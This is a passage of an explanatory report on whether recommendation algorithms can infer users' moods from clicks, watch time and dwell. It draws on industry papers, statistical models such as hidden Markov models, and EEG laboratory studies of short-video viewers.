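# Can recommendation algorithms tell how a user feels? Inferring mood from clicks, watch time and dwell

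## What recommenders record and what the words for feelings mean

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, posts or products to show a person. TikTok's For You feed, YouTube's homepage and X's main timeline all depend on one. These systems work mostly from engagement signals, which are records of what a person does, such as clicks, likes, skips and the number of seconds spent on an item. People's feelings and what they watch affect each other, so researchers and companies have asked whether the same records could reveal how a person feels. The answer depends on what the software records and on which of several things "how a person feels" refers to.

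### One session, from request to log

Suppose Ruth opens a short-video app, which sends a request to the company's servers. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, says that its recommender must answer within half a second while more than 400,000 requests arrive every second. No large model could examine millions of videos in that time, so most services narrow the selection in stages.

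The first step is candidate selection, in which a fast, lightweight model picks hundreds or thousands of videos from the whole catalogue. X (2026), which has published code for its feed, draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by accounts the user doesn't follow that a similarity search matches to the user's history. TikTok says in its public description of the For You feed that only videos that have passed its initial moderation enter the pool.

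For each candidate, a second model then estimates the chance that Ruth will take each action on a list. X's model does this for fifteen actions, including liking, replying, clicking, dwelling, following the author, choosing "not interested" and blocking the author. TikTok's list is similar and includes finishing a video, skipping it and watching for a certain length of time.

To put the candidates in order, the recommender has to turn these probabilities into one number. X publishes its formula, a weighted sum:

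score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. With invented weights of 10 for a like, 2 for finishing the video and −50 for "not interested", a video with probabilities of 0.04, 0.50 and 0.002 for those actions scores 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.3. Another, with 0.02, 0.80 and 0.004, scores 0.2 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.6 and ranks higher, although Ruth is only half as likely to like it. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes merging many predictions into one score as standard in the industry, using a formula that engineers mostly design by hand. Neither X's list of predicted actions nor TikTok's includes a feeling.

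The recommender then re-ranks the items. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, for example because they share a sound, and X lowers the score of authors who appear repeatedly. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a video pipeline in which the last reordering happens on the phone.

The app then logs what Ruth does as she watches. She stays on the first video for 31 seconds and likes it, then swipes away the next one after two seconds. These records become input for later requests. For example, Kuaishou's OneRec model takes in a user's last 20 videos with their time stamps, play times, lengths and any likes, follows or dislikes. It also takes in 256 videos that drew high engagement, a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos, and fixed facts such as age and gender.

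OneRec replaces most of the separate stages with a single generative model, and in 2025 it handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests. But Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that generative recommenders still usually pass a hundred or more candidates to a separate ranker, and that OneRec does best when a second model picks from its 512 suggestions. The choice of architecture matters little for inferring mood, because both designs learn from the same kind of behavioural record.

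### The signals

*VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of publicly released logs from the short-video service of VK, the Russian social network. The logs cover 10 million users, almost 20 million videos and about 40.8 billion pairings of a user with a video. Each row holds the watch time, six yes-or-no actions, and some context, such as whether the person came from the feed or from search. Separate files give the user's age, gender and location, but the data set has no field for mood.

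The table shows how often each signal occurs, calculated from VK's totals, and how the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classifies it. The taxonomy grades signals by how deliberate they are, how much effort they take, whether they state a preference or only allow one to be inferred, and how clear their meaning is.

| Signal | Per 1,000 rows in the VK log | Classification |
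|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 1,000 | Ambiguous; long watching counts as deliberate and effortful |
| Like | 28.7 | Effortless, ambiguous |
| Opening the comments | 11.8 | Ambiguous |
| Share | 6.4 | Effortless, ambiguous |
| Click on the author | 2.1 | Effortless, ambiguous |
| Bookmark | 1.0 | Deliberate |
| Dislike | 0.3 | Effortless, ambiguous |

Time is therefore the only signal that every view produces. Two common measures are dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item after opening it or stopping at it, and view percentage, which is watch time divided by the video's length. TikTok (2023) calls finishing a longer video a strong indicator of interest. That may well be right about interest, but the taxonomy still lists watch time as an ambiguous signal, and its label "effortful" fits poorly with a feed in which the next video is one swipe away. VK's log also adds up repeat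 viewings of a video in a single row, so it combines the times from two viewings even if the person was in a different mood for each.

Writers disagree about which signals to call "explicit". Likes, shares and comments all count as explicit for He and colleagues. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, reserve the word for direct statements of preference, such as a rating or a tap on "not interested", and count likes as implicit. The narrower sense is more useful here, since the company can't tell from a like why the person pressed the button. Li and colleagues also interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms and found that many act with the algorithm in mind. Some quickly skip videos of a kind they normally enjoy because they want more variety, so a skip does not necessarily show displeasure.

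Explicit signals are clearer but scarce. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses a sample of Kuaishou users, of whom only about 29 per cent gave negative feedback on at least one video. Some companies therefore survey their users. YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in the feed about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. When Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests labelled a video a true match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model that Meta trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. Interest is easier to infer than mood, and Meta could check its inferences against the survey answers.

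### Emotion, mood and affect

Psychologists have never fully agreed on how to define feeling words, but the most useful distinction here is that an emotion is about something in particular, while a mood need not be. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, gives the example of a person who is dejected because a government failed to pass a law. That dejection is an emotion because it is about the law. The same event may also help to cause a depressed mood, but the mood is not about the law. It affects most of what the person experiences and makes further gloomy emotions easier to set off.

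Duration is a less reliable guide. Emotions are usually short and moods usually last for hours or days, but Ortony points out that some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours. One can also turn into the other. Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2019), in *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, describe anger that flares quickly and leaves an irritable mood behind. They also observe that engineers who build emotion-recognition systems often use "mood" and "emotion" interchangeably, so a paper on "mood detection" may describe software that detects emotions.

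Affect is the general word for both. An affective response is the feeling that one item, such as a video, produces in the person who sees it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reviews research on judgement that separates this "integral" affect, which comes from the thing in front of a person, from "incidental" affect, which the person brings from elsewhere. Both kinds are present when someone decides whether to keep watching.

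Most studies measure feelings on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from quiet to activated. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* gives an example of each combination: elation is pleasant and activated, calm is pleasant and quiet, anger is unpleasant and activated, and sadness is unpleasant and quiet. A system that estimates only valence cannot distinguish an angry user from a sad one. *Conscious experience and emotion* sets out a theory in which a person is always somewhere on these scales, even if only at a neutral point. On that theory, the question of how Ruth feels now has an answer even when no video has moved her.

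### Four targets

Ruth's brother phoned this afternoon with bad news about their father. She would rate her mood tonight at 3 out of 10, down from about 7 on most evenings. Ten minutes into her session, she sees a video of a dog misjudging a jump and sliding off a sofa. She laughs, watches it again and likes it.

A recommender that predicted the like was right, and it would have been right about amusement too if its designers had also trained it to predict that. This reaction to a single item is the first target, and Facebook built its affect model to predict such reactions.

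The second target is the mood she is in now. Software that read her laugh and her like as signs of a cheerful evening would be very wrong. To do better, it would have to solve the inversion problem, which means working back from behaviour to the mental state that produced it.

Ruth's usual mood is a third, easier target. A forecast of 7 every evening would be close on most days and four points off tonight. Researchers call this forecast the person-mean baseline. It doesn't use anything Ruth does on her phone, so a mood detector has to beat it to show that it can detect a change in her mood. The comparison depends on separating within-person variation (Ruth's bad evenings against her good ones) from between-person variation (Ruth against people who are gloomier or more cheerful in general).

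The last target is a mental disorder, which Ruth does not have. Clinicians diagnose depression from symptoms that persist for weeks and disrupt a person's life, and one evening at 3 is not evidence of that. If she had been depressed for months, she might still have laughed at the dog, and a recommender would have predicted the like just as well. An algorithm that sorts depressed from healthy users with some success may still be unable to identify which evenings are worse for any of them.

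### Asking people how they feel

To test a claim about someone's current mood, researchers have little choice but to ask the person. The standard method is experience sampling, which health researchers call ecological momentary assessment. A phone prompts participants several times a day, often at random moments, to report how they feel now or felt in the last hour. Asking about such a short period reduces the errors people make when recalling a whole week, but doesn't eliminate them, since a report on the last hour still depends on memory.

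The method also requires participants to interrupt what they are doing at unpredictable times. If they choose which moments to report, the data are no longer representative, as *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* explains. A meta-analysis of 68 data sets, *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors*, found that participants answered 81.9 per cent of prompts. A review of studies of adolescents and young adults, *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, puts the average at 77 per cent for studies with several prompts a day and 91 per cent for once-a-day diaries. The review's averages are somewhat inflated because 13 of its 48 studies had dropped some participants from the analysis. Among studies of self-harm in young people, *A Systematic Review of Ecological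 Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* found rates from 38 to 92 per cent, even though most of the studies paid participants.

The missing fifth would matter less if people skipped prompts at random. Someone who is upset or in the middle of an argument may be especially likely to ignore the phone, and those moments are the most important ones for training a mood detector. Mood ratings are also much sparser than viewing records. VK's totals work out to about 21 seconds of watching per row, so an hour of steady viewing at that pace covers about 170 videos, and a prompt at the end of the hour yields one rating for all of them.

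### How studies score a prediction

This research often uses correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (exactly in step).

R², the share of variance explained, is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a model's predictions account for. In a straight-line model with one predictor, it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.3 means the model explains 9 per cent of the variation. On new data, R² is negative if the model does worse than guessing the average answer for everyone.

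AUC applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is in a low mood. In that case, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen low moment a higher score than a randomly chosen moment that isn't low. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ordering yields 1. Recommender engineers apply the same measure to engagement. On a sample of the VK log, Poslavsky and colleagues obtained 0.50 from random recommendations and 0.60 from a simple model built to predict clicks. A gain on old logs does not always carry over to live use. He and colleagues repeatedly saw AUC improve for both watch time and interactions such as likes, but then saw interactions fall once the new model went live.

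All three measures can look good even when a model cannot detect changes in mood. Suppose Ruth rates her mood on three evenings as 8, 7 and 6, and her brother rates his as 5, 4 and 3. A program that always outputs 7 for Ruth and 4 for her brother explains 77 per cent of the variance in the six answers. But it explains none of the variance within either person's answers, because it gives each of them the same number every night.

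## Why the same click or watch fits many moods

### From behaviour back to the mind

A recommender can record without error that Ruth watched the dog video twice. To infer her mood from this, its designers would need a theory of how people behave in different moods, and they would have to apply it in reverse. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compares this task to sonar. The commander of a submerged submarine cannot see out and has only the times that sound pulses take to return. The commander can use physics to convert those times into distances, because the speed of sound in water depends in a known way on temperature, pressure and salinity. The need for a similar theory of behaviour is easy to overlook, because the meaning of a click seems obvious.

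The paper's other example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the owner discovers new foods. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that every bag gets eaten and orders bigger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry is very good at predicting what the owner will eat, but its data don't show what they would choose on reflection.

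Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues conclude that "more data alone are not a solution". Another year of records would help predict when the next bag will be empty, but wouldn't show whether the owner was glad to have finished the last one. Their conclusion is convincing for more records of the same kind, but other kinds of data can help, such as the small surveys the paper recommends.

An audit of Facebook found that, for white users in the United States, the main feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, the feed ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When researchers asked them directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern. The feed had apparently learned from quick, automatic reactions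 that its users would not endorse.

That case concerns preferences, but the paper also discusses fatigue, which is closer to mood. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift, yet the algorithms that learn from their diagnoses typically have no record of how long each doctor had been working. Preferences are fairly stable, so a company can estimate them by averaging over months of behaviour. A mood that lasts one evening leaves only one evening's data, so in this respect mood is harder to infer.

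### Long sessions people want and long sessions they regret

Three of the same authors have put the conflict between impulse and reflection into equations. In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a person watches one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the person's impulsive side, and they go on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise their deliberate side decides. The deliberate side gains an average value *v* from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The authors call *p* "moreishness", as with crisps, and *q* "span". The averages are:

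session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the part with 1 − *q* covers the items the person wanted to watch, and the part with 1 − *p* covers those they watched after they had had enough. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, two very different feeds produce sessions of the same length:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Items wanted | Net benefit |
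|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A company that sees only session length cannot tell these apart. If it makes the moreish feed slightly more moreish, raising *p* to 0.8, the average session grows to six items and the benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises further, the deliberate side, which decides whether to visit, expects a loss. The company would therefore see engagement rise steadily and then collapse as the person stops opening the app.

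The model is intentionally simple. For example, it treats the items in a session as interchangeable, and real companies record much more than session length. Kleinberg and colleagues use it to suggest other signals to check. A feed is probably moreish if people report less satisfaction after very long sessions than after moderately long ones. It is also probably moreish if many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, since the break gives their deliberate side a chance to act.

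The model has no variable for mood, but mood could easily affect the ones it has. A bad evening might leave Ruth too tired to stop, which raises *p*, or make her want distraction for longer, which raises *q*. Either would lengthen her session, and so would a better selection of videos on a cheerful evening.

### How much one long watch adds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. Take some invented figures: 15 per cent of Ruth's sessions happen when she is in a low mood, and she gives a long watch to 50 per cent of videos in those sessions and 40 per cent in the others. (Laboratory studies, which come next, measure how closely viewing and feeling are really related.) After one long watch, the probability of a low mood is:

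(0.15 × 0.50) / (0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.40) = 0.075 / 0.415 = 18 per cent

The estimate barely moves from 15 per cent because long watches are almost as common in other moods, and those moods account for many more sessions.

The effect of further signals is easiest to calculate using odds. The odds of a low mood start at 15 to 85, or 0.18. If the signals are independent, each long watch multiplies those odds by 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, so seven long watches raise the probability of a low mood to 46 per cent and eight raise it to 51 per cent.

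Eight long watches in a row would be unusual, however. Even in a low mood, Ruth gives only half of her videos a long watch, and each short watch multiplies the odds of a low mood by 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. One long and one short watch together multiply the odds by just 1.04. In a typical low-mood session, the probability of a low mood therefore passes 50 per cent only after about 85 videos, or half an hour of viewing at the pace of the VK log. After a full hour, it would reach about 85 per cent. On these figures, a company with complete logs could build a useful mood detector from very weak signals, but only if every video supplied independent evidence.

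### Signals that repeat one another

Independence here means that, once Ruth's mood is fixed, a long watch of one video doesn't make a long watch of the next more likely. This is rarely true of real sessions. Suppose Ruth wants to cook risotto and watches a recipe to the end. The app then shows her seven more recipes, and she watches those too. If she watched all eight because she wanted to cook risotto, they are no more evidence of her mood than one long watch, and the right estimate is still 18 per cent, not 51.

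What people click and watch also depends on what the feed shows them. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) addresses this problem for outside researchers, who can't see the recommender that influenced the social media behaviour they study. It averages over a range of recommenders that might have been at work, to better estimate what users would do by themselves. A company knows what it showed and can correct for that more directly, but it still has no record of what the user was doing off screen.

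*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a designer ignores such links. The software in the study combines many unreliable signals to guess a hidden yes-or-no fact. It is not given the right answers, so it estimates each signal's reliability from how often the signals agree. When two signals agree for some unrelated reason, the software counts that agreement as evidence that they are reliable. The resulting error grows with the number of hidden links, and extra unlabelled data do not remove it. In a test on real data, the unlabelled approach reached an F1 score of 64.8 out of 100 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms). A correction designed to withstand linked signals raised the score to 68.1, while the same amount of labelled data gave 71.8.

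Ruth's mood may also change while the app is gathering evidence. If her brother texts with better news after twenty minutes, everything the app recorded before then relates to a mood that has passed. The videos can also change her mood, and feed experiments test this directly. Designers can give older signals less weight, but that leaves less evidence to add up. If only the last 20 videos count, a typical low-mood session raises the estimate from 15 to 21 per cent.

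### Opposite readings of the same log

These calculations assumed that the company knows how Ruth behaves in each mood. Without mood reports, it would have to estimate that from the same log, and the log can support opposite answers. Suppose there are only two moods, good and low, and consider two versions of Ruth:

| | Sessions in a good mood | Long watches, good mood | Long watches, low mood | Long watches overall |
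|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches longer when happy | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% |
| Watches longer when low | 40% | 30% | 70% | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54% |

The company sees 54 per cent either way. But a long watch means a 78 per cent chance of a good mood if Ruth watches longer when happy, and a 22 per cent chance if she watches longer when unhappy. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different settings produce exactly the same data, because no amount of that data can show which settings are right.

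Looking at several videos per session solves part of the problem. If every session had the same long-watch rate of 54 per cent, Ruth would give long watches to two videos in a row 29 per cent of the time and to three in a row 16 per cent of the time. For both versions of Ruth, the actual figures are higher, at 33 per cent for two in a row and 22 per cent for three. From these frequencies an analyst can work out that she has two kinds of session, with a long-watch rate of 70 per cent in 60 per cent of sessions and 30 per cent in the rest. The analyst still can't tell which kind is the good mood, because both versions of Ruth produce identical frequencies for sequences of any length.

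Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues face the same ambiguity. Their method, which uses no labels, estimates how strong each signal is but not whether it is evidence for or against the hidden fact, so they assume that no signal is misleading on average. No such assumption is safe for mood, because a person might watch longer when happy or when low.

### Hidden states and their names

A hidden Markov model extends this idea to moods that change. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with fixed probabilities, and that each state has its own typical behaviour. Software then searches for the states and probabilities that best fit the recorded sequence.

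*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows that short sequences of observations are enough, in principle, to recover such a model. With a yes-or-no signal, the exact frequencies of all sequences of three consecutive observations are enough for two states, and those of all sequences of nine are enough for five. The result covers all but a negligible set of exceptional cases and assumes that the analyst already knows how many states there are. But it holds only "up to label swapping", meaning that the names of the states can be exchanged without changing the predicted data, so five names can be assigned to five states in 120 equally valid ways. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves a similar result for a more elaborate model, with the same exception.

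Netflix has used a model of this type. In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) describe a test of a new recommender on about 24 million users. They fitted a hidden Markov model to 180 days of viewing by a tenth of those users and called the hidden states "user moods". For each day, the model uses whether the person watched anything, whether they started, continued, finished or rewatched a title, and roughly how long they watched, all relative to their own habits. The researchers chose five states because a fifth clearly improved predictions of later days and a sixth added little.

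They named these states mostly inactive, low-activity, rewatch-heavy, continuation-heavy and broad-engagement. The names describe viewing behaviour, and Netflix did not ask anyone how they felt. Ruth might rewatch an old sitcom after her brother's call, and a neighbour might rewatch the same one while feeling content on a Sunday. The model could place both of them in the rewatch-heavy state.

Other researchers give their measures more psychological names. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) simulates users with three hidden quantities motivated by "cognitive reserve", "emotional satisfaction" and "self-congruence", and acknowledges that these are the modellers' definitions. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a system that computes "emotion" from clicks, views and purchases, but notes that the results reflect patterns of association rather than emotions as psychologists define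 them. Another system in the survey represents a user's emotional state by typing and mouse activity, including how long they hold down each key. Such measures may be related to feelings, but their names are not evidence of this.

### When the model leaves something out

Label swapping would be a problem even if the model were otherwise correct. Models of behaviour are usually also misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches how people behave. A two-state model of Ruth's viewing will tend to split her sessions by whatever affects her watching most. If her rate of long watches changes between 40 and 50 per cent with her mood, but is 60 per cent at home and 20 per cent on a crowded train, the two states will mostly separate train from home.

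Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains how a model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about its causes. Economists sometimes infer how much people value different drinks from what they buy. If shoppers want cold drinks on hot days and the data leave out the temperature, the model will attribute some of the weather's effect to taste, though it may still predict purchases well. Its "utility" variable then doesn't match the shoppers' actual utility. In the same way, a variable labeled "mood" may not measure a user's mood, even in a model that predicts clicks well.

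More data can fix overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in a small data set, but not misspecification. Steinhardt's example of misspecification is a straight line fitted to a curve. The line's slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, however many points there are. A mood model fitted to evening sessions could fail in the same way on Ruth's mornings. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by how well it predicts in many different situations, including what happens after someone intervenes. For a feed, that would mean checking whether the supposed moods still predict behaviour after the company changes what it shows.

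Inferring satisfaction from behaviour depends heavily on assumptions about how users choose. *MTRec* (2025) tries to recover a "mental reward", the satisfaction a user gets from each item, by assuming that users act to maximise their total reward. The method allows for randomness in the reward but not for the impulsive choices in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. For someone on the moreish feed, it would therefore treat the three unwanted items as evidence of satisfaction.

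The Netflix study acknowledges a similar weakness. Its estimates for each state depend on the model having the right number of states. Otherwise, each estimate blends the effects in several true states. The study used predictive fit to guide its choice of five states, but the number that best predicts viewing may not be the number of moods people have.

### What a few mood reports can do

A company can supplement its unlabelled logs with users' reports of their moods. If the logs already show that sessions come in a few kinds, a small number of reports might be enough to name them. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) analyses this approach of finding groups in unlabelled data and using labelled data to name them. For *K* groups, the number of labels required grows roughly as *K* log *K*. In the simplest case, with five equally common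 groups that never overlap, it takes about 11 randomly timed reports on average to get at least one from each. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) reviews older results in which the error falls exponentially as the number of labels grows, although these assume unlimited unlabelled data.

Users are already used to surveys, so asking them to report their mood would be a small burden. But the groups in the data have to correspond to moods. Dan and colleagues don't require a perfect match, but their simplest method, a majority vote, works only if the correct label is the most common one in each group. Suppose Ruth's sessions fall into two groups of equal size, with a low mood in 20 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. A majority vote would label both "not low". Their alternative method chooses the most likely pairing of labels with groups. Given enough reports, it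 would probably label the 20 per cent group "low mood", which would be wrong for 80 per cent of the sessions in that group. Even establishing that the two groups differ would take about 200 reports from each, by a standard sample-size calculation.

Reports from other people could fill the gap only if those people behave like Ruth. *The Inversion Problem* proposes surveying a small sample and extending the results to people and posts with similar characteristics. That seems reasonable for interests, but it may not work for mood. Suppose Ruth watches 50 per cent of videos for a long time when her mood is low and 40 per cent otherwise, while her brother watches 40 per cent for a long time when his mood is low and 50 per cent otherwise. If they have low moods equally often, their combined rate is 45 per cent in both moods, even though each person's watch time changes with mood.

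Partial success would still be useful, and *The Inversion Problem* gives search engines as a precedent. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranked results partly because they come first, and engineers corrected rankings for this bias without working out anything else about what searchers were thinking. For feeds, the paper suggests comparing quick signals with more deliberate ones. Posts that many people click on but few read to the end deserve more caution than posts that do well on both.

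### When a state needs no name

A modern recommender may not need to name moods. OneRec takes in a user's recent videos with their play times, and a model trained on such sequences can develop internal patterns that function like moods. If Ruth skips several loud, fast clips and stays with slow ones, the model's internal state changes and it recommends more slow ones. The result is the same whether she is sad or only tired, as long as she wants slow clips in either case. Netflix's states, whose names describe viewing rather than feelings, were also good enough for the company's purpose. Lan and colleagues found that the new recommender increased the number of active days among people in the continuation-heavy and broad-engagement states, with little evidence of benefit for the rest.

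A state that nobody has matched to a feeling is enough, then, when the recorded behaviour is a fair measure of what the person wants and the state shows up in that behaviour soon enough to act on. When Ruth opens the app after her brother's call, both conditions may fail. Her history ends with yesterday's cheerful session, so the first videos will suit a mood she is no longer in. Later she might watch three videos about losing a parent to the end. They could be comforting her or making her feel worse, and she might watch them the same way in either case. Distinguishing the two would not help a model predict watch time, so a model trained to do that would probably offer a fourth.

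Naming the mood also matters when a company wants to do something other than choose the next video. To hold back gambling advertisements on Ruth's bad evenings, or let her correct a wrong guess about how she feels, it would have to know which internal state corresponds to a bad evening. To find out, it would need enough reports of her mood to show that the state changes with her mood and not with her train journeys.

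## Laboratory studies that compare viewing behaviour with reported feelings

To find out how closely likes and watch time follow feelings, researchers need to record both for the same person and video. In *EEG-SVRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), all at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did this with 30 students and 3,657 video views. They asked the students to rate every video and measured their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp.

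### Thirty students and a short-video feed

Each student received a new account on a popular short-video platform and used it for ten hours over a week so that the recommender could learn their tastes. In the laboratory, they put on an electrode cap and watched videos on a phone in four or five 15-minute sessions. Each session contained personalised recommendations, a random selection, an equal mix of the two, or videos the platform chose without using the student's history. Students could like a video or swipe it away at any time, and a video they left alone played again.

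After each session, the students saw the first few seconds of every video again and rated it from 1 to 5 on six scales. The scales were valence, arousal, immersion (how involved they had felt), interest (how well the video matched their own interests), picture quality and sound quality.

Students liked 35.9 per cent of the videos in personalised sessions and 21.4 per cent in random ones. In mixed sessions they liked 35.4 per cent, even though half of the videos were random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other videos in a session influence how people respond to each one, so a like may not be purely a reaction to the video that received it.

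### How closely likes follow feelings

Liking a video correlated with interest (0.56), immersion (0.53) and valence (0.51). View percentage correlated with interest (0.52) and immersion (0.50), and more weakly with valence and arousal.

These are strong relationships by the standards of psychology, but they still allow large prediction errors. A correlation of 0.51 means that likes account for 26 per cent of the variance in valence ratings. Using likes to guess each rating would make the typical error only about 14 per cent smaller than guessing the average every time.

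The correlations may also slightly overstate how closely likes track students' ratings. The paper reports one correlation for each pair of measures and does not separate within-person from between-person variation, so part of each correlation may come from students who like more videos and also give higher ratings in general.

Both kinds of behaviour were most closely related to interest. Ruth would probably rate the videos about losing a parent high on interest and low on valence, and her view percentage would mostly reflect her interest.

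### Predicting the ratings with and without brain signals

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well five standard recommendation models could predict the likes and the ratings. The basic version of each model received only the identities of the student and the video. A second version also received the student's EEG from that viewing. The table gives the AUC for likes and for valence.

| Model | Likes, basic | Likes, with EEG | Valence, basic | Valence, with EEG |
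|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| DeepFM | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| AFM | 0.719 | 0.724 | 0.641 | 0.658 |
| Wide & Deep | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| DCN-V2 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.586 | 0.625 |

Every basic model predicted likes better than valence. However, the models predicted valence from the identity of the viewer and the video, without using watch time or likes. The test therefore measures how well a company could guess a reaction that way, not how well behaviour reveals feelings.

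Even that prediction probably depended heavily on who was watching. The 3,657 views covered 2,636 different videos, so at least 1,615 videos appeared only once. When the test included one of those, the model had no earlier views of it to learn from and could rely only on how the student usually responded.

EEG improved the valence predictions of all five models, but only three of the gains were statistically significant. The weakest model improved most, by 0.039, and the best model improved by only 0.001. For likes, only one of the five models improved significantly. Because the EEG was recorded during viewing, a company could use it to interpret a video that someone had already watched, and perhaps to choose the next one, but not to decide whether to show that video.

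Brain recordings may pick up effects that ordinary logs miss. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Opinion Polarization on Short Video Consumption*, found that likes and watch time were poor measures of how polarised videos affected viewers, while EEG showed changes in brain activity. Their later paper, *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content in short video scenarios* (2025), found that a week of such videos led to distinct patterns in both behaviour and brain activity. A change in brain activity does not by itself identify a feeling, so researchers still need viewers' own reports to interpret it.

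### From one video to a whole session

*Understanding User Immersion in Online Short Video Interaction* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a related Tsinghua paper, compares reactions to single videos with satisfaction over a whole session. Its 30 participants, who appear to be the same students, rated their satisfaction with each video and each session. The paper uses "mood" for the valence and arousal ratings of individual videos, which are affective responses in this report's terms.

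| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction with the video | Correlation with satisfaction with the session |
|---|---|---|
| View percentage | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Like | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Arousal rating | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Valence rating | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Immersion rating | 0.81 | 0.48 |

View percentage explains 30 per cent of the variance in satisfaction with a single video but only 8 per cent of the variance in satisfaction with a whole session. If the researchers compared each video's view percentage with the session rating, some of this drop was unavoidable, because one video is a small part of a 15-minute session. Averaging view percentage over the session might predict satisfaction better. But someone can enjoy several videos and still be dissatisfied with the session. The students' own valence ratings also became much less informative at the session level, so the problem is not confined to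 behavioural signals.

Time spent is a poor guide to immersion over longer periods too. In both a survey with 214 valid responses and a week of browsing at home by the students, He and colleagues found that immersion rose over roughly the first one or two hours of browsing and then fell. Deep absorption may also be rare on social media. For *Flow on Social Media?*, Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026) asked 40 students to report activities that had produced "flow", a state of deep and effortless concentration. Only 2 per cent of the 673 reports involved social media.

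He and colleagues also tried to predict whether a student would rate a video as highly immersive. With the student's age, gender and experience of short videos, plus features of the picture and sound, their best model was right 69.1 per cent of the time. Adding EEG data raised this to 70.1 per cent.

### The mood a student arrived with

Neither Tsinghua paper measures how the students felt before the first video. If Ruth had taken part on the evening of her brother's call, the data might show that she liked the dog video and gave it 5 for valence, but they would not include her 3 out of 10.

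Averaging a student's valence ratings over a session would not isolate the student's mood, because a low average could come from a bad day or from a dull random selection of videos. To separate the two, experimenters would need to ask students about their mood on arrival and then see whether those in different moods respond differently to the same videos.

Memory is a smaller problem. Students rated the videos in the order they had watched them, so each rating came roughly 10 to 15 minutes after the viewing. They said in interviews that they could remember the videos, and it helped that the clips were short. But someone who remembers giving a video a like may rate it higher to be consistent, which would make likes look more informative than they are.

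### Touch, movement and gaze

Phones can record more than likes and watch time. In *How Do You Feel Online?*, Ruensuk, Cheon and colleagues (2020) collected data on touch, phone movement and the user's eyes while 20 people browsed their own Facebook feeds in a quiet office. A button beneath the feed, labelled "How do you feel now?", became available every three minutes. This question measures current mood more directly than a rating of one video does, although the answer may still reflect whatever the person has just seen.

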